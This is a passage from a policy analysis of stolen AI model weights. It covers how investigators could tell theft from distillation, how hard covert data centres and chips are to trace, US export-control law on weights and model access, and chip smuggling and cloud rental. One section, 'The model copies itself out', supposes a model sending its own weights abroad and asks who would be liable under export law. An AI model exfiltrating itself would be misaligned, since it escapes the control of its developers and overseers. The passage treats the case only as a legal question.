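Investigators can test a host's claim that it distilled a model rather than stole it if they have both sets of weights, since a distilled model starts from different weights, but they may not be able to if they have only the models' answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that distillation moved a student model's fingerprint measurably closer to its teacher's, although the two shared no weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. What a model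 calls itself is also poor evidence. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which could have happened simply because so many of ChatGPT's answers are on the internet.

A planted phrase helps distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled model, because a distiller would not know to ask for the phrase and so the distilled model would not usually learn the response. A developer can also mark its answers to catch distillers. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to divide the possible next words into a green list and a red list at every step, and make the model slightly favour green words. A model trained on the answers picks up some of that preference.

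If a watermark marks a share γ of words as green and a suspect model chooses green words at a higher rate *g* over *n* tests, the p-value is at most exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)²). With half the words green, a rate of 52 per cent over 10,000 tests gives an upper bound of about one in 3,000. One method makes the watermark easier for a student model to learn. On a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the expected p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 without reducing the quality of the teacher model's answers.

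The developer's software adds the watermark as the model chooses each word, so the watermark is not in the weights. A thief running only the weights would produce text without it. Finding the watermark in a host's output therefore suggests distillation, meaning that the host trained its own model on the developer's output. But the host might also have stolen the weights, or the developer might have trained the stolen model on its own watermarked text. The developer can also check its records for the distiller's questions. If the model was never released, a distiller would have had to break into the developer's systems to ask them.

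### A copy that nobody outside can query

A state agency could run its copy on a closed network, where outsiders can't obtain the weights or the model's answers. Investigators would then have to look for physical signs, but the 32 chips that comfortably run Kimi K3 use so little power that they would find almost nothing.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how data centres become harder to detect as they get smaller. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. With 1,000 H100s, its cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The paper cites a test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

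Satellite images would show the building that housed a national programme with 25,000 chips. But they would not show what the chips were doing, and in China the building would be one of many like it.

Investigators can also trace the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. Even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But one research group counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace only 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would find most of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. A search with gaps of that size will not find 32 chips, and a state may repurpose chips it already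 had.

Insiders are a better source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective ways to check what a country is doing with AI. A host needs people to get the stolen model working and to maintain the machines. A small secret team leaves fewer people to recruit, but a single engineer who brought out the model file would let investigators compare its weights directly with the original's.

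A model's output may also help identify it. An agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves code, commands and messages behind. A hacking group's sudden improvement is weak evidence of a stolen model, because the group may have downloaded a free model or rented a better one. The text the agent leaves could be stronger evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested text without any access to the model that produced it. They repeated the last part of a training run, such as the final one per cent, several times with the data in different orders, then checked whether the text fitted the original model better than the reruns. In their experiments, a few hundred tokens could be enough.

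For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, ten such reruns would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 39 days, which a leading developer could afford. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works on a model of that size. A match would not show whether the hackers had stolen the model or used it through an ordinary account, so the developer would have to search its logs for the same text. If the developer had never given outsiders access to the model, a match would be very hard to explain innocently.

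The best evidence about a closed network may come from a spy or an intercepted message, and a government that publishes it risks losing the source.

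## Export controls on model weights

A government that is sure a foreign host has a stolen model still needs a law to act under. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from particular countries and buyers, but officials wrote them mostly with companies' sales in mind, and the American regulations have had no entry for model weights since November 2026.

### How the American rules work

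The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American export controls, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 734*, which sets out their scope, covers nearly everything in the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need the government's permission for export, such as a pencil sent from Ohio to Canada.

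Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on five facts, according to BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability*: what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it, what they will use it for, and the exporter's other conduct, such as financing a foreign weapons project. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with its own code, and puts everything else in a category called EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most customers without a licence, but they need one for North Korea, for the military-intelligence services of China and Russia, and for most companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that BIS considers a risk.

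Under US law, sending a file abroad is an export, and so is carrying it out of the country on a laptop. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to the engineer's country. This "deemed export" rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. Moving an American item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, which may also need a licence.

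### Weights on and off the control list

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* gave model weights their own export classification for the first time. The classification, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in closely allied countries. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that open-weight models were exempt because nobody can contain a model after its developer has published it.

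The rule also applied to weights trained outside the United States on chips subject to American controls, which included nearly all advanced chips. A French laboratory that trained a large closed model on Nvidia's chips would have needed an American licence, or an exception, to send it out of France. The rule covered fine-tuned and compressed versions too, so a host could not have escaped it by training a copy a little further.

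On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. An agency can't repeal a regulation with a press release, though many people assumed the announcement had ended the rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to bring a case.

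BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, in a rule that mostly concerns foreign companies' remote use of American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions the rule rescinds. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, adds that BIS deleted the rule on foreign-trained weights and the definition of "model weights". Unless another entry covers a particular model, its weights are now presumably EAR99. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

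### The June 2026 order

Five months before it removed weights from the list, the same administration used export controls in an order that led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June. The order was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. Anthropic's letter covered every foreign person in the world, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Reddie, the order came after an Amazon researcher reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

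Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how this second ground justifies stopping a Canadian lawyer from using Fable.

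A second letter, on 26 June, allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

### Whether access is an export

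Anthropic had not sent its weights to anyone. Its customers typed questions and received answers, and lawyers disagreed about whether that is an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. A deemed export requires somebody to release technology or source code, and a user of Fable never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. It is therefore hard to see why answering a question should be a deemed export because users can distil a model from its answers, as the government might argue.

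BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that providing remote access to computers or software was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that this applies only if users cannot download the software or receive any of its code. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access. That suggests BIS does not already have this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

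In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials think a model could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards. This is a reason for the government to have such a power, but it doesn't show that the regulations grant it. A better argument, which Harvard Law Review credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology. For instance, a detailed explanation of how to make a controlled item is information needed to produce it. But Anthropic's letter covered the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with controlled items.

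The critics seem to be right about the regulations as they stand, though one of their arguments is weak. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software because so many people were using its models. That exclusion requires the software to be available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic's customers never had a copy of the model, so they could not have passed it on.

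No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order went beyond the export-control statute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented it. If BIS sent another company the same kind of letter, that company would have no precedent to cite against it.

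Sending model weights abroad is much easier to classify as an export than giving foreigners access to a chatbot, because a file that leaves the country is a "transmission out of the United States". Harvard Law Review also accepts that giving a foreigner access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

The EAR cover software, meaning programs, but they cover other information only if it is "technology", meaning roughly what somebody needs to develop, produce or use an item. Weights are a very long list of numbers and do not obviously fit either definition. BIS had classed them as technology under 4E091, but that entry has gone. A defence lawyer would certainly raise this. A court would probably still find that weights are either technology or part of a program, since otherwise the controls would cover the trivial code in an AI system but not its most valuable part.

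### Whether a thief needed a licence

Export law punishes anyone, including a thief, who exports something without a licence they needed. Theft is a separate offence under other laws. If an honest person could have sent the same file to the same recipient without a licence, the thief has not broken the licensing rules.

The next table applies this to the weights of a large closed model leaving the United States. It assumes that the weights are subject to the EAR and that no other entry on the control list covers them.

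| Recipient | Licence needed under 4E091 | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A state agency in North Korea | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese or Russian military intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company on the Entity List | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
| A Chinese company on no list | Yes | Probably not |
| A Dutch company | Yes, unless the exception for allies applied | Probably not |

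An unlisted Chinese laboratory is one of the most likely users of a stolen model, and the law is now weakest against such laboratories. Export rules may not require a licence even when Chinese intelligence steals the model. The rule on military intelligence covers the intelligence bodies of armed forces, so the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, may fall outside it. If the ministry's hackers copied an American model for an unlisted company, prosecutors would have a simple hacking case, but it would be doubtful whether the theft also broke export controls.

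BIS could close this gap quickly. Mayer Brown suggests putting AI models in the bureau's temporary category for items it has not yet classified. But a new entry would help only with later thefts. For a theft before 19 November 2026, prosecutors might still try to rely on 4E091, which was formally in force. The defendant would answer that the government had publicly promised not to enforce it.

### How the rules follow a stolen item

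General Prohibition Ten comes closest of any part of the EAR to covering hosts. It forbids a person to "store, use, loan, dispose of, transport, forward, or otherwise service" an item while knowing that somebody has broken the export rules in connection with it. Loading a stolen model onto a server is storing it, and running it is using it. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a provision about goods smuggled to Libya, shows that the prohibition also binds "a non-U.S. Third Party". No licence exception applies to the prohibition.

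The prohibition applies to a later handler only if the item is still subject to the EAR, somebody has violated the export rules in connection with it, and the handler knows this. Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and a handler can't avoid it by deliberately not looking. The Dutch data-centre company in the earlier example is not liable while it has no idea what its customer is running, but it may be if it sees good evidence of a violation and keeps the customer.

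General Prohibition Ten applies only if there has been an export violation, and the theft of a model does not always involve one. Suppose a hacker copies an American model for an unlisted Chinese laboratory, which then runs it on rented servers in Malaysia. If the laboratory needed no licence to receive the model, the prohibition does not apply to the Malaysian company, even if the company knows the model is stolen. If the laboratory later gives a copy to North Korea, that is an unlicensed reexport, and anybody who knowingly handles that copy is in breach.

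The repeal of 4E091 removed a control that, if enforced, would have made almost any theft of a leading closed model for a foreign user a violation from the start. The control would also have bound anyone who later handled the model and knew about the violation.

Where the export rules apply, a person who wilfully breaks them faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under BIS's *Part 764*, the chapter on enforcement. BIS can also issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from American goods, software and technology.

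### A hacker abroad takes weights from an American server

Under the EAR, causing the release of technology or software "to yourself or another person", with a password or by other means, requires the same authorisation as exporting it. A North Korean hacker who downloads an American model has therefore made an unlicensed export to himself. Anyone who knowingly sells him the password is also liable, because the regulations treat passing on a key or password much like passing on the technology or software it unlocks.

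A developer whose model weights are stolen has not exported anything. The list of violations does include "permitting" someone else's violation, so BIS could in theory accuse a company with careless security of permitting the thief's export. Accusing the victim of a break-in this way would be novel, and it would be hard to show that a company permitted something it knew nothing about.

Anyone who later handles the stolen weights is bound by export controls if the hacker needed a licence. These handlers are easy to identify in the North Korean case, where there is clearly a violation, but American law has less effect in North Korea than in any other country.

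### A foreign employee takes the weights

The theft may involve two exports. One may be a deemed export, which the company made when it gave the employee access to the weights. That would be lawful for employees of most nationalities now that weights are unlisted. If a court decided that weights resemble object code, giving the employee access would not be a deemed export.

The employee makes the other export by flying home with a drive or uploading the file. An American citizen who carried the same drive to Beijing would make the same export, so nationality matters only for the access, not the theft.

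A government worried about insiders could require licences for foreign employees, as the June letter did. But the letter kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from Mythos 5 for two weeks, though nobody had accused them of anything, and it would not have stopped an American insider. Leading developers employ many foreign researchers, so a permanent rule of this kind would probably harm the developers' work more than it would reduce espionage.

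### Thieves take the weights from a data centre in a third country

Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of its weights in the Netherlands, and Russian hackers steal it. The EAR still apply because the weights are of American origin. If the hackers copy the weights to Russia, they have made a reexport. If they only move the copy to another Dutch server, they have made an "in-country transfer", which needs a licence in fewer cases.

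The data centre is not an exporter, and it becomes liable only if it knowingly helps. The developer did export the weights when it sent them to the Netherlands. It can store an encrypted copy abroad without this counting as an export, but only if it keeps the keys to itself and does not store the copy in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. Under the law, a thief who gets only the encrypted file has not yet received the technology, and the thief can't run the model either. But the exemption does not cover a model that is serving customers, because the chips need the decrypted weights.

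If the developer is French and trained its model in France, American export law may not apply. The old rule on foreign-trained weights would have covered a large closed model trained on Nvidia's chips. Now the American government would have to show that the model contains enough controlled American software or technology, which for most destinations means more than 25 per cent of the model's value. It is unclear how anyone would calculate the American share of a set of weights.

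### Someone posts the weights publicly

The EAR do not apply to unclassified software or technology that is "published", and they list posting it on a website open to the public as one way to publish it. They do not require the person posting it to own it. Read literally, the rule means that a thief who uploads stolen weights to a public site removes them from export control, and General Prohibition Ten no longer applies to anyone who downloads them.

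The government could answer that the developer's copyright still forbids people to share the file, so the weights do not meet the exclusion's requirement of availability "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It could also argue that nobody can publish something by stealing it. Either argument might persuade a judge, but the exclusion's text does not clearly support them, and a prosecutor would not want to build a case against a downloader on either one.

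The person who posted the weights is in a weaker legal position than the people who downloaded them. He may claim that the upload was only publication, but if he or someone else had already taken the file abroad without a required licence, publishing it does not undo that violation.

BIS could change the rule to cover stolen weights that have been published. It already controls some published encryption software and published computer files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts. The change would have no practical effect on thousands of anonymous downloaders, but it would give large cloud companies a reason to refuse to run the model, and they own most of the chips that a model of this size needs.

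### The model copies itself out

If a model in the United States sends its own weights to a server in another country, that transmission is by definition an export. But every violation on BIS's list begins with "No person may", and a model is not a person under American law. So either no one is legally the exporter, or the law has to treat the developer as the exporter.

Treating the developer as the exporter is more plausible here than after a hack, because no outside criminal is involved and the developer was running the software that sent the file. If a company's faulty backup program copied controlled drawings to a server in China, BIS would hold the company responsible, and it can impose civil penalties without showing intent to break the rules. A criminal case would require wilful conduct, which would be hard to show unless somebody at the company had foreseen the escape and let it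 happen.

General Prohibition Ten depends on an earlier violation, so if no person committed one, a foreign host that finds the model on its servers and keeps it may not be in breach. The government would have to establish that the developer broke the law before it could use the prohibition against the host. The developer would presumably resist that, even though it wants the host to stop hosting the model.

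### What licensing can and cannot do about thieves

The main difficulty in all five cases is that licensing only works on people who ask for permission. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of getting the June letter because it has offices, employees and customers in the United States. Even if BIS knew where to reach a hacking unit in Pyongyang, the same letter would have no effect on it.

Supporters of controls can reply that even if the rules have no effect on the thief, they could make developers guard their weights better. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and the 2025 rule would have required some foreign data centres to meet security standards in return for a general permission to receive chips. But a developer that keeps its weights in the United States and shares them only with Americans never applies for a licence, so BIS cannot impose conditions on it this way.

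The EAR's treatment of encryption software suggests a better method. A company that makes controlled encryption software available online is treated as exporting it unless it takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". BIS could write a similar rule for weights, making a developer that protected them badly responsible for an unlicensed export if somebody stole them. The rule would cover even developers who never send anything abroad. It would also give companies a strong reason to hide thefts, though BIS already reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations and increases them for those that discover a significant violation and deliberately don't disclose it, which would help somewhat.

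Controls can also put pressure on companies that a thief depends on. A cloud provider that buys American chips has a lot to lose from a denial order, even if no American court could imprison its directors. If BIS is worried about a particular host, it can tell a provider by letter that it needs a licence to supply that host with any item subject to the EAR, and the provider could then no longer claim it did not know. American citizens, wherever they live, are also barred from working in support of Chinese or Russian military intelligence, even on items outside the EAR. An American engineer who helped either country's military intelligence run a leaked model could be liable even if the model was no longer controlled.

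These measures work best against a host that rents its computers or buys them openly, and have very little effect on a Chinese state laboratory that already has its chips.

### The encryption precedent

People who doubt that weights can be controlled often point to the controls on encryption in the 1990s. The American government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but dropped the case without charging him. His supporters also printed PGP's source code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

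President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less strict control list in a November 1996 order that the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still cites. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. A printed book of encryption code is still outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but the same code on a disk is subject to them unless it meets certain conditions.

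The comparison with PGP fits a leaked model. Once LLaMA was on a file-sharing network, export controls could not stop it from spreading, just as they had not stopped PGP, and they would hardly apply anyway because they exclude published material.

The comparison with encryption is much less convincing for a model that is still secret. Encryption rests on published mathematics, so a competent programmer could write an encryption program, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Nobody can work out the weights of a leading model from a published paper, and training an equivalent takes a huge number of chips. The encryption program PGP also ran on an ordinary home computer, which no leading model does.

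A ban on exporting weights would also hurt Anthropic and OpenAI far less than the encryption rules hurt Netscape, which had to offer foreigners a deliberately weakened version of its browser. Anthropic and OpenAI want to sell access to their models but have strong commercial reasons to keep the weights to themselves. Zimmermann, in contrast, wanted everyone to have his encryption program, and American software companies were eager to sell strong encryption abroad. Free-speech arguments against a ban on exporting weights would probably be weaker too. Programmers persuaded some judges that source code is speech because people can read it, but it is difficult to make that argument about a model's trillion numerical weights.

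Export controls on encryption delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years because companies like Netscape obeyed them, but they failed to stop people who did not want to obey. Controls on model weights would have the same problem with thieves, even if they suited honest companies better than the encryption controls did.

### China and American allies

China proposed export controls in October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. It does not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft therefore distinguishes weights from access in roughly the same way that critics of the June letter think American law does. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases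 is exempt, as in the United States, and new open-source exports would get a simpler licensing process. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft is meant to protect Chinese technology, and it gives an American developer no way to recover a stolen model. The draft might still matter if a Chinese company had a stolen copy and wanted to pass it on. Beijing could use its own licensing rules to forbid the transfer, perhaps to keep the model for itself. A company in China is much more likely to obey that order than an order from Washington.

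America's allies do not appear to have a specific control on model weights. Most of them base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which civilian technologies with military uses to control. Its list had no entry for weights when BIS created 4E091, and every member, including Russia, must agree to add one. Allied governments can usually still stop an unlisted export if they know it is for a weapons programme or, in some cases, a foreign army. That might cover a British model sent to Russian military intelligence, but probably not one sent to an ordinary Chinese company.

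The American rule on foreign-trained weights partly made up for this while it existed, because it covered large models trained in allied countries on American chips. Since its repeal, control over the export of a model trained in Paris or London has depended mainly on French or British law. Washington could ask its allies to write their own controls, but the June order has probably made them less willing. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the two models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Governments that saw the United States use export controls this way may be more interested in securing their own access to American models than in helping to restrict access for others.

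## Export controls on chips and cloud computing

A government that cannot keep a stolen file from a host can still try to deny the host the computers to run it. Chips suit export controls much better than files do, because they are expensive, very hard to make, and have to travel by truck or aeroplane. The argument for denying hardware goes like this:

1. A stolen model needs advanced chips.
2. A few countries control the supply of those chips.
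3. Export controls keep the chips from the host.
4. Therefore the host cannot use the model on a large scale.

The premise about supply is well supported for now. The claim that controls keep chips from the host is much weaker. Whether the host needs advanced chips depends on what it wants to do.

### How advanced the chips have to be

American rules define an advanced chip mainly by how fast it calculates. BIS scores a chip by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The main threshold is a score of 4,800. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. A second test divides the score by the chip's area, so that a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by selling one big chip as several small ones.

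Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the limits. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, also counted how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower links. BIS changed the test a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* notes that the new version also required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just below the threshold. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which scores about 2,370.

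Memory usually limits a running model, so a score based on calculating speed is a poor guide to how well a chip runs one. Seventeen H20s could hold Kimi K3 and would together read its weights slightly faster than twenty H100s. The permitted H20 was therefore at least as good as the forbidden H100 for running a few copies of a stolen model.

American officials eventually took memory into account in April 2025, when they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed. By then Chinese companies had bought about a million H20s. China can still buy weaker chips without a licence, and the House Select Committee on the CCP gives Nvidia's L20 and L2 as examples. Thirty-three L20s have enough memory to load K3. They could read its active weights fast enough to write at most about 210 tokens per second for a single agent. They would be much slower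 in practice because they lack fast links to each other, but that could still be enough for a hacking unit willing to wait.

A host needs advanced chips only if it wants to run thousands of agents or train the model much further. Weaker chips can do some of that work, but the host needs many more of them, along with more electricity and engineers.

### Who controls the supply

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The fast memory they use comes mainly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

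The US government claims authority over most of this through the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment derives from them. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so a chip made and sold entirely outside the United States can still need an American licence. BIS used a version of this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

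China is far behind in making its own advanced chips. The committee cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors, after adjusting for quality, and made about 3,090 times as much of the special memory in 2025. The institute expected the memory ratio to fall to 70 in 2026 as Chinese factories opened.

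But running a stolen model doesn't take a chip industry as large as America's. According to the same estimates, the memory China makes in 2026 would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's current processors, equivalent to about 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s. At two agents per B300, the rate measured on the similar GB300, that is enough for about 110,000 agents, about twice the 50,000 in the national programme imagined earlier. The 2026 figure is a forecast, and China would have other uses for those chips, but a year's domestic production could support a very large secret programme if Beijing gave it priority.

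China also spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024. At American urging, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and the committee credits that ban for China's continued inability to make the most advanced chips at scale. Chinese factories could still buy the older generation, and China's share of ASML's sales of those machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. The premise about supply therefore holds for China today but may not in five years. It should hold for much longer for Russia, Iran and North Korea, which have no comparable chip industry, unless China decides to supply them.

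### What the rules allow in December 2026

Whether a chip export needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and who is behind the buyer. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and BIS added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in January 2025. The committee wants BIS to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The table gives the position for some likely buyers.

| Chips and buyer | Rule |
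|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips, called Blackwell, to a company in China | Licence needed, which BIS normally refuses |
| H200s and similar chips to a company in China | Licence needed, with a decision case by case |
| L20s to a Chinese company on no list | No licence needed |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | Licence needed |
| Advanced chips to a Malaysian company | Licence needed since 19 November |
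| Advanced chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence needed if the seller reports the deal |
| Advanced chips to Russia, Iran or North Korea | Licence needed, which BIS almost always refuses |

The policy on H200s is the most important of these for a Chinese host. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse sales of H200s to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that are also on sale in the United States. According to the committee, the rule caps the number of chips and requires an independent American laboratory to test them. Beijing then approved purchases of at least 400,000 chips by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. That is about sixteen times as many as the national programme would need if each H200 served as many agents as a GB300. An H200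 would serve fewer, but more than a sixteenth as many, so the chips would still be enough.

Supporters of these sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software, and therefore on chips that Washington can cut off. The committee answers that China uses the imports to keep its best models competitive while it builds its own industry. It quotes a Chinese industry official, Wei Shaojun, as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Both sides could be right about the long run, but the sales help the host of a stolen model, because a laboratory with H200s would not have to adapt the model to Huawei's chips.

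Congress may soon tighten the rules. On 8 December the armed services committees released the final text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, though a former White House official quoted in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) said its sponsors had softened it.

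The bill had not become law by 9 December, but Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members of both parties support these measures. Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025. As described so far, the 18-month ban would not cover the H200, so the bill might leave open a Chinese host's largest legal source of chips.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

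There is no reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The best-known estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is very wide because the estimate relies heavily on press reports and on what sellers claimed to have.

Court cases give harder evidence about fewer chips. The House committee's report, from the spring of 2026, lists these.

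| Date | What investigators alleged | Value |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A shell company in Singapore posed as the final buyer of servers bound for China | Not given |
| August 2025 | A Californian front company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
| November 2025 | A Florida property company exported chips through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million received from China |
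| December 2025 | Warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters" | At least $160 million |
| March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates diverted servers, and used dummies to fool auditors | $2.5 billion |
| March 2026 | Three people tried to order 750 servers through front companies in Thailand | $170 million |

American prosecutors brought every case except the Singapore one. The 750 servers average about $227,000 each, or $28,000 per chip if each server holds eight. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 88,000 chips, and the total for all the American cases would be roughly 100,000. The real number would be lower if many of the servers held newer, more expensive chips.

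These cases leave out every smuggler who was not caught and include shipments that never arrived, so they are not a random sample. One case accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the money, and the total would have been far smaller had investigators missed it. Most of the charges were still unproven when the committee wrote, although one defendant in the December case had pleaded guilty.

At least some restricted chips seem to reach leading laboratories. The committee cites press reports that DeepSeek was developing a model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips, which no company may legally sell to China. A senior American official later confirmed this to Reuters and said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia.

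The evidence suggests smuggling tens of thousands of chips is possible but takes a large organisation and a lot of money, which exposes it to informers and auditors. Smuggling 32 chips takes four servers, and the smallest plausible total for 2024 is more than 300 times as many chips.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

A host does not have to import chips if it can use them over the internet. The committee found in the spring that Chinese companies could use advanced chips through the cloud without restriction. It cited reports that Alibaba was training its Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres. ByteDance got its 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had previously owned about $100 million of hardware.

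The case that changed American policy involved Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American prosecutors are also looking into whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips into China. The company denies wrongdoing.

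BIS responded in November with the same rule that took model weights off the control list. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre abroad that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Data centres and chip sellers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule makes an exception for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

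The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster says the rule restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, which include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

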